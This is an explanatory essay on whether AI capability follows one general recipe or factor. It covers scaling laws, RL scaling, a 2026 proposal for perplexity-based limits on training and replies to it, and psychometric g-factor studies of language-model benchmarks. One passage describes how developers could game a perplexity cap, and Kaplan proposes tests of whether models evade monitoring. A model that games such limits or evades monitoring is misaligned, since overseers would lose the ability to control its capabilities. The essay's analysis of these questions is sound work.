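In his short essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that use more computation had eventually beaten methods that relied on human knowledge of the subject. He proposed no algorithm. In chess, Deep Blue won in 1997 through massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program in an understanding of the game. The same happened in Go 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat hand-written knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and in computer vision, learned features replaced hand-designed ones. Sutton called the lesson bitter because building in knowledge usually helps at first and satisfies the researcher, but later holds back progress.

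In a post on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander connects this with Frederick Jelinek's joke that his speech recogniser improved whenever he fired a linguist. Alexander then describes both brains and language models as a "blob" that performs better across many tasks when it is bigger, better arranged and has more training data. "Better arranged" covers a great deal, since someone had to find the arrangement, and most of the blobs people tried before the current one disappointed them.

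Sutton's generalisation is about which research strategies have won, and it could hold even if there is no single algorithm for intelligence. The winners in his examples used different algorithms. The chess program searched through moves, early speech recognisers used hidden Markov models, and vision systems used neural networks that learned from labelled pictures. Sutton's view is also far from the idea that a mind contains a simple formula. He wrote that the contents of minds are hopelessly complex, and that researchers should build in only the methods for discovering that complexity.

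The lesson is also easier to apply in hindsight. Genetic programming, which evolves programs by mutation and selection, is general and can use any amount of computation, but it hasn't produced anything like a language model. Human knowledge also still matters in some systems, such as AlphaFold 2, into which DeepMind built facts about protein geometry and evolution. Even whether language models fit the lesson is disputed. Sutton told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that they use enormous amounts of both computation and human knowledge, which they take in through their training text, and that he expected systems that learn from experience to overtake them.

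### What scaling laws predict

Since 2020 the main evidence that one recipe keeps working has come from scaling laws, fitted equations that predict a language model's loss from its size and training data. Loss measures how badly the model predicts text. The model reads a passage in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model with a perplexity of 7 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens.

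Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published an influential set of these laws in 2020. Developers use them to plan expensive training runs. *Scaling Laws*, a chapter in an online textbook, explains that teams fit a curve to small models, extend it to a large one, and commit a year of computing time based on the result.

The best-known fit is from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who trained over 400 models:

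$$L = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and D is the number of training tokens. The two fractions are the loss added by limited model size and limited data. Their model Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, which gives the first row below.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Penalty for limited size | Penalty for limited data | Predicted loss |
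|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 0.017 | 0.045 | 1.75 |

Each row takes about 100 times as much computation as the one above it, since training computation is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by tokens. The first hundredfold increase reduces the loss by 0.12 and the next by 0.06. Enlarging the model alone would have reduced the loss less, because with 1.4 trillion tokens the data penalty stays at 0.163 however many parameters there are. The need for more data was the paper's practical point. Chinchilla used about as much training computation as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with four times as many parameters, but outperformed it because it had far more data.

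The curve has no threshold at which it bends or jumps as the number of parameters grows. It has a floor of 1.69, which represents the unpredictability of the text itself. Even an ideal reader can't know whether the next sentence will begin with "The" or "A". The floor limits how well anything can predict this text, but doesn't directly limit what a model can do.

The constants are less certain than they look. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reconstructed the data from one of the paper's charts and found that the published equation fitted it poorly. Their own fit was

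$$L = 1.82 + \frac{482}{N^{0.348}} + \frac{2085}{D^{0.366}}$$

The refit equation predicts a loss of about 1.97 for Chinchilla and 1.89 for a model with ten times as many parameters and ten times as much training data. The original equation's prediction for the larger model, 1.81, is slightly below the new equation's floor, so according to the refit, no model of any size could reach it. Both equations fit models near Chinchilla's size almost equally well, but they give different limits on how far scaling can reduce the loss.

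Any such fit also holds the recipe constant, and better training methods or different text would change the numbers. A scaling law can therefore show how much more a developer gets by continuing with a recipe, but not when someone will find a better one. According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, far less than outsiders had assumed, because algorithms had improved faster than computing budgets had grown.

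It also doesn't predict abilities. We can't tell from a fall in loss from 1.94 to 1.81 whether a model can now prove a theorem or find a security flaw. The debate over emergent abilities is about whether abilities can appear suddenly while loss falls smoothly.

### Reinforcement learning and reasoning time

Learning to predict text, now usually called pretraining, is only the first stage of training. In the reinforcement learning that follows, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Developers can also let a finished model write out more reasoning before it answers, which uses more computation per answer.

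By early 2025 many people thought pretraining had stopped yielding worthwhile gains. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, cited growing evidence that it "may be hitting a wall" and noted that companies were turning to reasoning instead. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes the same shift. OpenAI scaled up pretraining by another factor of ten for GPT-4.5 and soon retired the model. Reinforcement learning, meanwhile, produced o1, o3 and GPT-5, which were much better at hard mathematics and software work.

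These methods have their own scaling curves, which are easy to misread. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* discusses the charts OpenAI published with o1, which show the model's accuracy on a school mathematics competition rising in nearly straight lines as computation increases. The horizontal axis is logarithmic, so each equal step to the right multiplies the computation by the same factor. The line for reinforcement learning is about half as steep as the line for reasoning time. If 100 times more reasoning raises a score from 20 to 80 per cent, the same improvement from reinforcement learning takes 100 squared, or 10,000, times more computation.

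Devvrit Khatri and colleagues used over 400,000 hours of processor time for a larger study of reinforcement learning, *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025). They found that as computation increases, success on a set of problems follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly, then quickly, and then levelling off. Different training methods levelled off at different heights, and a method that was ahead early could finish behind. Some levelling off is inevitable, because no model can solve more than 100 per cent of the problems. But if the final height depends on the method, more computation alone can't make up for a bad method.

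Progress on tests nonetheless sped up. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score began rising 90 per cent faster in April 2024, and that this roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and reinforcement learning.

Then pretraining started improving again. In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its models, measured on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the research organisation METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the way the loss was measured could account for the shape of the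 curve, and OpenAI admits that its sample of code was small. Still, what people took for a limit on pretraining in 2025 looks more like a pause.

### Perplexity as a speed limit

OpenAI released those figures to support a proposal by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. In an essay on 22 November (Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*), he argued that modern AI is much less varied than it looks. Developers use many techniques, but in his view these mostly harness intelligence that comes from one simpler process, training a model to predict a very large body of data. Prediction is equivalent to compression, because a program that predicts the next token well can store it in fewer bits. This is the closest a leading developer has recently come to defending the one-recipe claim, and the approach has had far more success than the proposals of Kurzweil, Wissner-Gross or Domingos.

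Pachocki wanted laboratories to agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until people can understand and monitor AI behaviour better. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI's scores had fallen from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8. (These scores are logarithms of perplexity, which is the same thing as loss.) Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea eight days later in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, and said these limits could loosen as safeguards improve. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) quotes their description of perplexity as the "closest approximation of model IQ" and points out that they didn't say where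 the first limit should be or who would enforce it.

Jared Kaplan, who had worked on the 2020 scaling laws and is now chief science officer at Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and praised loss as a research tool, but argued that it was a poor basis for a limit because it does not account for reinforcement learning. He illustrated this with OpenAI's models, using scores from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

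| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss but differ by up to 22 points. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but is less capable, so a loss limit set between them would have stopped the weaker model and allowed the stronger one. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning. Kaplan concluded that loss tends to indicate the least a model can do, not the most. He also worried that a limit on pretraining would push laboratories towards heavier reinforcement learning, which may be less safe.

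OpenAI's own curve shows the same gap over a longer period. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the later model was far more capable. He also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's complaint that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the scale. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes Pachocki, who expects further transformative abilities at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70 but writes that he doesn't know what they will be.

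In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure how much of a model's capability is not captured by its pretraining loss. He used loss and release date to predict the capability scores of 19 reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download, and the two together accounted for about 90 per cent of the variation. Among models with equal loss, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall. If the same is true of the leading laboratories, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Loss is clearly informative, but so is the release date, which presumably reflects better reinforcement learning and everything else that developers learned in the meantime.

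A company could also cheat. Ivanov gives the example of a model that assigns zero probability to any token containing the letter Z. The first Z in the test text makes its loss infinite, though the model could be brilliant in every other way. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, use the same example and expect subtler tricks that auditors would find harder to spot. If a company switches to a training objective other than predicting the next token, it may not be clear what counts as a trick.

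Comparing laboratories is difficult even if they are all honest. Suppose two models predict a 100-word passage equally well, with a total loss of 240. If one divides the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 200, their losses per token are 1.85 and 1.20. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so Anthropic's would look closer to any limit than they are. Dividing by characters instead of tokens would remove this distortion, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily test every laboratory's models on the same text.

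Pachocki had already acknowledged several of these problems, including the difficulty of comparing laboratories, advances made after pretraining, and the unknown floor of the curve. Larsen and colleagues still support his proposal as part of a larger set of restrictions, because slowing pretraining would gain some time. They doubt it would be enough, because they think today's pretrained models could plausibly become superhuman AI researchers through later training alone.

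The objections weaken the idea that one number measures a model's intelligence more than the idea of a general recipe. Reinforcement learning is a general method too, and Kaplan could agree with Pachocki that prediction supplies most of the raw material. A recipe with two or three general steps would still be short. But each step has its own curve, and developers can trade one step against another, so how far a model has gone along one curve doesn't determine what it can do. Kaplan would instead combine tests of whether models can evade monitoring, a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research, and a capability score such as the Epoch index, which is also a single number but comes from results on many tasks.

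## What correlated test scores show

A capability score that combines many tests is most useful if high scores on one test tend to go with high scores on the others. This is true of people, and psychologists have argued for over a century about why. AI researchers now apply the psychologists' methods to models, using benchmarks as the tests.

### Spearman's general factor

In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman compared schoolchildren's marks in subjects such as classics, French and mathematics with how well they could tell musical notes apart. Children who did well at one thing tended to do well at the others. Psychologists have since found the same pattern across many kinds of tests and many cultures. They measure it with correlations, which are 1 when two sets of scores rise exactly in step and 0 when there is no linear relationship. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like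 capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) puts the average correlation between people's scores on different mental tests at about 0.45 to 0.50.

Spearman proposed that a single general factor, g, lies behind these correlations. The simplest way to extract something like it is principal component analysis. A statistician rescales the tests so that each has a variance of 1, then finds the weighted total of the scores that varies most from person to person. (The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise bigger weights alone would increase the variance.) This total is the first principal component, and its share of the variance is the proportion of the differences in scores that one number can capture.

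Suppose there are four tests and every pair has the same correlation, r. The best weights are then equal, at 1/2 each. The variance of the total is 1/4 of the sum of four variances, each equal to 1, and twelve covariances, each equal to r (six pairs, counted twice). That comes to 1 + 3r. The four tests have a total variance of 4, so

$$\text{share} = \frac{1+3r}{4}$$

When four tests are uncorrelated, the first principal component still accounts for 25 per cent of the variance, so that share isn't evidence of a general factor. With a correlation of 0.47 between tests, which is typical for people, the share is 60 per cent. The same correlation gives only 51 per cent on 12 tests, because the share for K tests is (1 + (K − 1)r)/K, where r is the correlation. Percentages from short and long sets of tests therefore aren't directly comparable. Nor are they directly comparable with percentages from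 factor analysis, a related method that tries to separate what tests share from what is specific to each one.

### Correlations without a common cause

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) distinguishes two meanings of g. Psychometric g is a statistical summary of the correlations between test scores, and hardly anyone disputes that it exists. The g scores from independently built sets of tests correlate at over 0.95, and g helps predict people's education, job performance and health. Psychological g is a single capacity that causes the correlations. Spearman thought of it as "mental energy", and the psychologist Arthur Jensen as the speed or efficiency of the brain. The claim that intelligence is one quantity requires something like psychological g. Oldenburg and colleagues point out that realists about intelligence tend to believe in it, while pluralists treat g as a convenient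 construct.

At least three other explanations produce the same correlations without a single cause.

In 1916 Godfrey Thomson suggested that the mind has a great many small, independent abilities and that each test draws on a large sample of them. Suppose there are 1,000 equally important abilities and each test uses a random 500. Any two tests then share about 250, half of what each one uses, so their scores correlate at about 0.5. This is roughly the correlation psychologists observe in people, even though the model includes no general ability.

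In 2006, Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed mutualism, the idea that abilities start out independent but help each other develop. For example, a large vocabulary makes reading easier, and reading then adds to the vocabulary. Even a little help can make abilities correlate. If two abilities start out uncorrelated and equally variable, and each grows by a quarter of the other's starting level, their correlation rises to 0.47.

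Process overlap theory, which Kristóf Kovacs and Andrew Conway published in 2016, starts from the fact that most tests require several mental processes at once. Some of these, such as controlling attention, are needed in nearly every test, while others are specific to words or shapes. Someone who can't keep their attention on a problem will do badly on both a verbal test and a spatial one, even if their vocabulary and spatial skills are excellent. The scores correlate because the tests share a few processes that can limit performance on all of them.

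A table of correlations can't show which of these accounts is right. An experiment that changes one ability and measures the others is more informative. If mutualism is right, teaching children more words should eventually improve their scores on tests that have little to do with words. On Thomson's account, it should help only with tests that use the abilities they practised.

### The general factor in language models

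Ilić and Gignac took language models' scores on 12 tests from a public leaderboard. They cut the list from 3,862 models to 591 because many were near-copies of each other. The tests covered mathematics, reading, common sense and specialist knowledge. All 66 correlations between pairs of tests were positive, with an average of 0.73. A general factor accounted for about 66 per cent of the variance, compared with 40 to 50 per cent in people. The general factor alone didn't fit the data well, so their final analysis also included a narrower factor for knowledge and reading.

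Part of the difference from people arises because a model can answer thousands of questions without getting tired, which makes its scores more reliable, and more reliable scores correlate more strongly. Among the six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63. The tests were also less varied than a good human intelligence test, with nothing on spatial ability. Ilić and Gignac called their factor "artificial general ability" because they couldn't tell whether it reflected intelligence, in the sense of coping with new problems, or achievement, meaning how much the models had already learned. They left the question open, though Krakauer describes them as having settled on achievement.

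Larger and more recent analyses also find a strong general factor. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) compared six possible structures for the answers of more than 4,000 open models to individual questions on six benchmarks. They preferred a structure with a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark, which matched the answers better than a general factor alone. Their ranking by general factor agreed fairly well with the leaderboard overall (a rank correlation of 0.86), but less closely at the top, where only one model in the leaderboard's top 1 per cent was also in theirs.

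In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analysed leading models as of July 2026, including closed ones. Of 421 configurations (each one model at one reasoning setting), 96 had scores on all 12 benchmarks. The first principal component captured 79 per cent of the variance. Under a rule Zhu had chosen in advance, the four benchmarks that imitate paid work or require models to use tools over many steps did not form a separate group, though one might expect them to.

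Researchers disagree about how many factors there are. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) found three in the scores of 29 models, and Zhu mentions a later study that found eight. The number depends on the tests and on the rule for deciding which factors are big enough to keep. The *ADELE technical blog* adds that this kind of analysis needs tests that cover most of the relevant abilities. Psychologists spent decades building such a set for people, and the right set for AI may be different.

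### Epoch AI's index

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines 41 benchmarks into one scale. Hardly any model has taken all of them, so Epoch relies on overlaps. If some models have taken both an old benchmark and a new one, their results show how much harder the new one is, and this links models that have taken only one of the two. The method gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope s, so that

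$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s(C-D)}}$$

On a benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1, a model with a capability of 130 should score 27 per cent, one at 150 should score 73 per cent, and one at 170 should score 95 per cent. The second 20-point improvement in capability adds much less to the score because there is less left to get right. Newer benchmarks can still distinguish the stronger models, so the index can keep rising after older benchmarks stop being useful.

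The index has arbitrary units and no maximum. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It likens the index to an IQ test and warns that a highly specialised model can score low despite being excellent in its own field.

The formula allows each model only one capability, so the index can't by itself show that one is enough. That depends on how closely the predictions match the real scores. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a very good match. It also describes a principal component analysis of the underlying scores, in which the first component captured about half the variance. This is less than in the other studies, but the benchmarks were more varied and Epoch had to estimate many missing scores.

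A second component was on the borderline of statistical significance. Models that scored high on it were good at long tasks with computer tools but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and this had not made its models at the time exceptional at mathematics.

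### Why models improve together

Later models are better than earlier ones at almost everything. In a sample that runs from GPT-2 to a recent model, scores on almost any two benchmarks will therefore correlate strongly, much as height and vocabulary do in a school with children of all ages. Epoch AI gives this warning about its own figures, a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks of the same type and 0.68 between benchmarks of different types.

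One way to try to correct for release date is to predict each model's score from its date and analyse only the differences between actual and predicted scores. When Krakauer did this for 19 models on five benchmarks, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90 to 77 per cent. Zhu's first factor fell from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent of the variance the benchmarks share, but the 95 per cent interval for the change ran from a 5-point rise to a 33-point drop, so the sample was too small to establish a real fall. A general factor remained in both cases. Because later models really are more capable, the correction also removes some of the differences in capability it is meant to reveal.

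Model size has a similar effect. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) studied open models on 19 kinds of reasoning task and found that one factor accounted for 72 per cent of the shared variance. Kearns argues that this factor is largely a proxy for the number of parameters. Correcting for size reduced the average correlation from 0.64 to 0.48. The statistical model Kearns recommends includes size and rescales the scores to follow an S-shaped curve. No single factor dominates in that model, and the two largest account for 41 and 36 per cent.

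This is weaker evidence against a general factor than it looks. Kearns also tried the rescaling without size, and the two largest factors accounted for 41 and 37 per cent of the variance. Most of the change therefore came from the shape of the curve, and whether models have one main ability or two shouldn't depend on a statistical choice like this.

Scores could also rise together because most developers train on overlapping collections of internet text. This resembles Thomson's account, because a model that has learned more of the small facts and techniques in that text will do better on every test that samples them. Developers can also train for the benchmarks they know people watch. A company that prepares its models for ten well-known tests at once will raise all ten scores, and the correlations between them, without necessarily improving anything the tests have in common.

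Epoch's essay describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" one, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" one, each ability takes separate work, but developers pay for all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world. Similarly, if the car companies with the most money made better engines, brakes and seats, cars would show a general factor caused by budgets. The essay treats Claude's uneven profile as slight evidence for the contingent world.

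### Whether the factor is weakening

Krakauer argues that the general factor in AI rose and has now begun to fall. He collected scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks, with more than half the entries missing, and divided the models into four periods. The table uses the four benchmarks with the best coverage for this purpose, which test general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and coding. The fourth column shows the result of applying the formula for equal correlations to his averages.

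| Period | Models | Average correlation | Share if correlations were equal | Share Krakauer reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92.5% | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 57% | 64% |

The formula works for every row but the last, where the correlations must be far from equal. Unequal correlations can only raise the first component's share of the variance, because it can give more weight to the tests that correlate more strongly with each other. Suppose three tests correlate with each other at 0.8 and with the fourth at only 0.06. The average is 0.43, as in the last row, but the first component captures 65 per cent of the variance while giving the fourth test almost no weight.

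Krakauer attributes the fall to the arrival of reasoning models and tools, which helped with some tasks more than others. But the last figure comes from four models. He warns that his samples are too small for firm statistical conclusions, and that he can't run the standard check for a second factor with four models and four tests. His better evidence is a fall from 92 to 77 per cent on five benchmarks between the second and third periods, with seven models in each. When he instead added the models one by one to a single sample, the share on four benchmarks never fell below 90 per cent.

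Correlations could also fall because the tests became too easy. If every new model scores between 90 and 95 per cent on a benchmark, the remaining differences come mostly from luck and badly written questions, so there is no reason to expect them to match the differences on another benchmark. Krakauer discusses this saturation as a problem for comparing periods. Zhu's newer and larger sample, which uses mostly harder tests, still has one dominant component two years after Krakauer's last period began.

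Krakauer also looks for trade-offs that the general factor may hide. After subtracting the first component from the scores on five benchmarks, he finds that seven of the ten remaining correlations are negative, with an average of −0.24, and concludes that models gain some abilities at the expense of others. The subtraction itself produces most of this result. When the first component weights five tests almost equally, as his does, what remains of each model's scores has to add up to roughly zero, so a model that is above its own average on one test must be below it on others. This alone produces an average correlation of about −0.25, whatever the models' abilities. The pattern among the pairs may still be meaningful, since competition mathematics and graduate-level science stayed positively correlated, as did school arithmetic and coding.

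### What a general factor can predict

When tests share a strong general factor, one score can be predicted from the others. Zhu tested this by hiding each of the four work-related benchmarks in turn and predicting it from the other eleven. A simple average of the eleven accounted for 77 per cent of the variance in the hidden scores. Using three factors instead of one average raised this to 81 per cent and improved predictions for most of the other benchmarks too. The improvement disappeared with a different family of prediction methods, although those were less accurate overall. A single index is a good first guide for choosing between models, and separate scores add a little.

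Such predictions are safest for models and tests like those in the sample. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) found a general factor across 156 models on ten benchmarks, then gave ten recent models and a small group of people tests that psychologists use on patients. In one, the test-taker opens boxes to find hidden tokens and has to avoid boxes that can't contain one. People mainly struggled to remember where they had looked, and scored about 98 per cent when they could see a record of their moves. The models always had that record, yet several scored close to zero on the harder version when they had to read the boxes from a picture. Adding a text description that contained no new information raised GPT-5's score from 63 to 99 per cent. The factor that describes how models differ needn't be the one that describes how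 people differ.

A general factor also doesn't show that a model has a single mechanism inside it. Evidence for that would have to come from training. If developers trained a model only on coding and it also became much better at medicine and law, this would support Epoch's deep world, especially if the new tests were unlike anything in the training data. Epoch notes that such tests are hard to find because outsiders don't know what the models were trained on.

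Correlations are even less informative about thresholds. Suppose three models of increasing size score 10, 20 and 30 on one test and get the same scores on another. The correlation between the tests is 1. If the models instead score 10, 11 and 90 on both tests, the correlation is still 1, even though scores now jump sharply between the second model and the third.

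## Whether minds can be ranked on one scale

A general factor describes how the members of one group differ on one set of tests. A scale for every mind would also have to cover tasks that no test includes and minds quite unlike theirs. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that no such scale exists.

### The argument against a single scale

Like Legg and Hutter, they define intelligence by how well a system achieves goals across a range of environments. Their argument then runs roughly as follows:

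1. A mind can be good at achieving one kind of goal in one kind of environment and bad at achieving other goals elsewhere.
2. There are very many kinds of goals and environments.
3. There is no uniquely correct way to sort them into kinds or to decide how much each should count.
4. So any single score depends on someone's choice of categories and weights, and a different choice, just as reasonable, would give a different score.

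The first two premises are hard to deny, so the argument depends mostly on the third. Suppose someone lists the types of task, weights them and gives a system an intelligence of 3.56 according to "Model X". Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that there will always be a Model Y, about as plausible, that gives a very different number. A more sophisticated formula, such as one with a heavy penalty for failing at something important, only adds another choice. The Legg–Hutter measure has the same problem because its scores depend on which reference machine is chosen.

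One could use human abilities to decide how much weight each ability gets, but then the scale measures resemblance to people. Humans can't detect electric fields in water or talk to dolphins by echolocation. An essay in The New Atlantis took the pluralist view that it isn't really meaningful to ask whether a dog, a crow or a chimp is the most intelligent. It also isn't obvious which human abilities belong together. Picking out objects in a cluttered room takes very complex processing, but it may have little in common with solving verbal puzzles.

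Chilson and Schwitzgebel add that a single number loses a great deal of information if different abilities are only weakly correlated. They cite the psychologist Howard Gardner for the view that human intellectual skills correlate poorly. This is their weakest point, because people's scores on different mental tests correlate fairly strongly, and language models' scores correlate even more strongly. Their case is stronger when they compare species, or people with machines, where there is much less evidence that the same abilities correlate.

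### Strange intelligence

The paper builds on work by Susan Schneider, who uses the term "savant systems" for AI that is far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others. Today's chatbots are her main example. To make them behave like a normal person, developers would have to make them worse at many things as well as better at others. Schneider therefore warns that AI may never go through a humanlike stage before it becomes superintelligent.

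Someone who believes in a single scale could accept this warning. Hikers can take different paths to a summit, but they all pass the three-quarter mark. An AI could likewise pass through human-level intelligence with a mix of abilities unlike a human's. Chilson and Schwitzgebel go further and deny that intelligence has a well-defined summit or three-quarter mark.

They also have reservations about the word "savant", because it has been used to stereotype autistic people. They prefer to call AI "strange intelligence", in contrast to the "familiar intelligence" of a typical human. Familiarity is a matter of degree. For example, a dog's mind is more familiar than an octopus's. A system can also act as people do while working quite differently inside. The Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, checks only this outward familiarity.

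A mind very different from ours is likely to make mistakes that seem strange to us. Researchers can alter a photograph so slightly that people see no change but an image classifier gives it the wrong label. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues showed that the classifiers were responding consistently to real patterns in the images that people can't see. Some critics had taken the errors as proof that classifiers don't grasp the categories they use. But people fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that a silly error is no better evidence against a system's general ability than an excellent IQ score is for it.

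They blame the opposite conclusion on belief in a single scale. If intelligence had only one dimension, they write, one egregious mistake would show that a system was nowhere near our level. But that follows only if a mind that can do a hard task never fails an easier one. Epoch AI's index also has one dimension, yet its formula predicts that a strong model will get a few easy questions wrong.

### Intelligence compared with strength

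In a 2023 post on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander defends the ordinary use of "intelligence" by comparing it with "strength". When he says that Mike Tyson is stronger than his grandmother, he means that Tyson would beat her at weightlifting, boxing, wrestling and so on. These abilities go together often enough that one word can stand for all of them, and nobody has to believe in an essence of strength to use it. But if Tyson would beat Arnold Schwarzenegger at boxing and Schwarzenegger could lift more, there may be no answer to which is stronger. Similarly, Einstein is more intelligent than a toddler, but it may make no sense to ask whether he was more intelligent than Beethoven.

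Alexander also argues that if arm strength had nothing to do with grip strength, and neither helped anyone win fights, people should stop talking about strength. As evidence that intelligence is a useful concept by the same test, he notes that scores on the verbal and mathematical parts of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, have a correlation of 0.72, compared with 0.76 for the grip strength of people's two hands. The chess champion Garry Kasparov scored 135 on an IQ test, which is higher than about 99 per cent of people but much less exceptional than his chess. Alexander thinks it is fair to be surprised both by how strongly abilities are correlated and by how much they can still differ within one person.

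Alexander differs from Chilson and Schwitzgebel mainly over how often a comparison between two minds has a clear answer. Alexander doesn't think every pair of minds can be ranked, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that a chess program is narrower than a person by almost any plausible standard.

The analogy between intelligence and strength works well for comparing similar models. Good health strengthens all of a person's muscles, and more training data can improve many of a model's abilities at once. But a person who has one strong muscle tends to have others partly because human bodies are built alike. A forklift can lift far more than Mike Tyson but can't unscrew a jar, so whether it is stronger depends on the job. Comparing a language model with a person is similar, because they are built so differently.

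The computer scientist Scott Aaronson passed on a related question to the psychologist Steven Pinker, who has defended the general factor as a statistical finding. The question was why the factor shouldn't still be meaningful well beyond the highest human level. It might be, for a person whose abilities had all improved through the same causes that make some people more able than others today. But a machine could reach superhuman levels by another route, and then its abilities wouldn't have to rise together.

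Alexander's other example, about feedback, is a box of steroids with a very tight lid. Anyone strong enough to open it can take the steroids and become stronger. This "strength explosion" requires no essence of strength. Alexander sees earlier intelligence explosions in the invention of writing, which let people pass on what they had learned, and in adding iodine to the diet, which raised IQs. He concludes that an AI intelligence explosion is a coherent idea, but leaves open whether one will happen.

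The box also shows that a feedback loop may need only a small part of the bundle. Opening the lid takes a strong grip but not strong legs. For AI, the equivalent of grip strength is skill at AI research, which is itself a collection of skills. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents inside the company complete such work without human help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the figure was 79 per cent for monitoring training runs but 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models, a difference that a model's overall rank wouldn't show.

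### Rankings that hold under any weighting

A partial order is a ranking that can leave some pairs unranked. One system outranks another without dispute if it is at least as good at every task and better at one or more. Suppose two systems have these scores out of 100:

| System | Mathematics | Programming | Counting objects | Average, equal weights | Average, half the weight on mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
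| A | 95 | 80 | 40 | 71.7 | 77.5 |
| B | 60 | 70 | 90 | 73.3 | 70.0 |

The last column gives programming and counting a quarter of the weight each. B is ahead with equal weights, and A is ahead if mathematics counts for half. Both weightings are reasonable, so the scores alone don't say which system is more capable. Now suppose A's developers fix its counting:

| System | Mathematics | Programming | Counting objects | Average, equal weights | Average, half the weight on mathematics |
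|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, improved | 95 | 80 | 92 | 89.0 | 90.5 |
| B | 60 | 70 | 90 | 73.3 | 70.0 |

If the weights are w₁, w₂ and w₃, the improved A leads by 35w₁ + 10w₂ + 2w₃. Weights can't be negative, so no choice of weights can put B ahead. A weighted average assumes that a point in mathematics is comparable to a point in counting, but an undisputed ranking requires no common unit, only the order of the two systems on each task.

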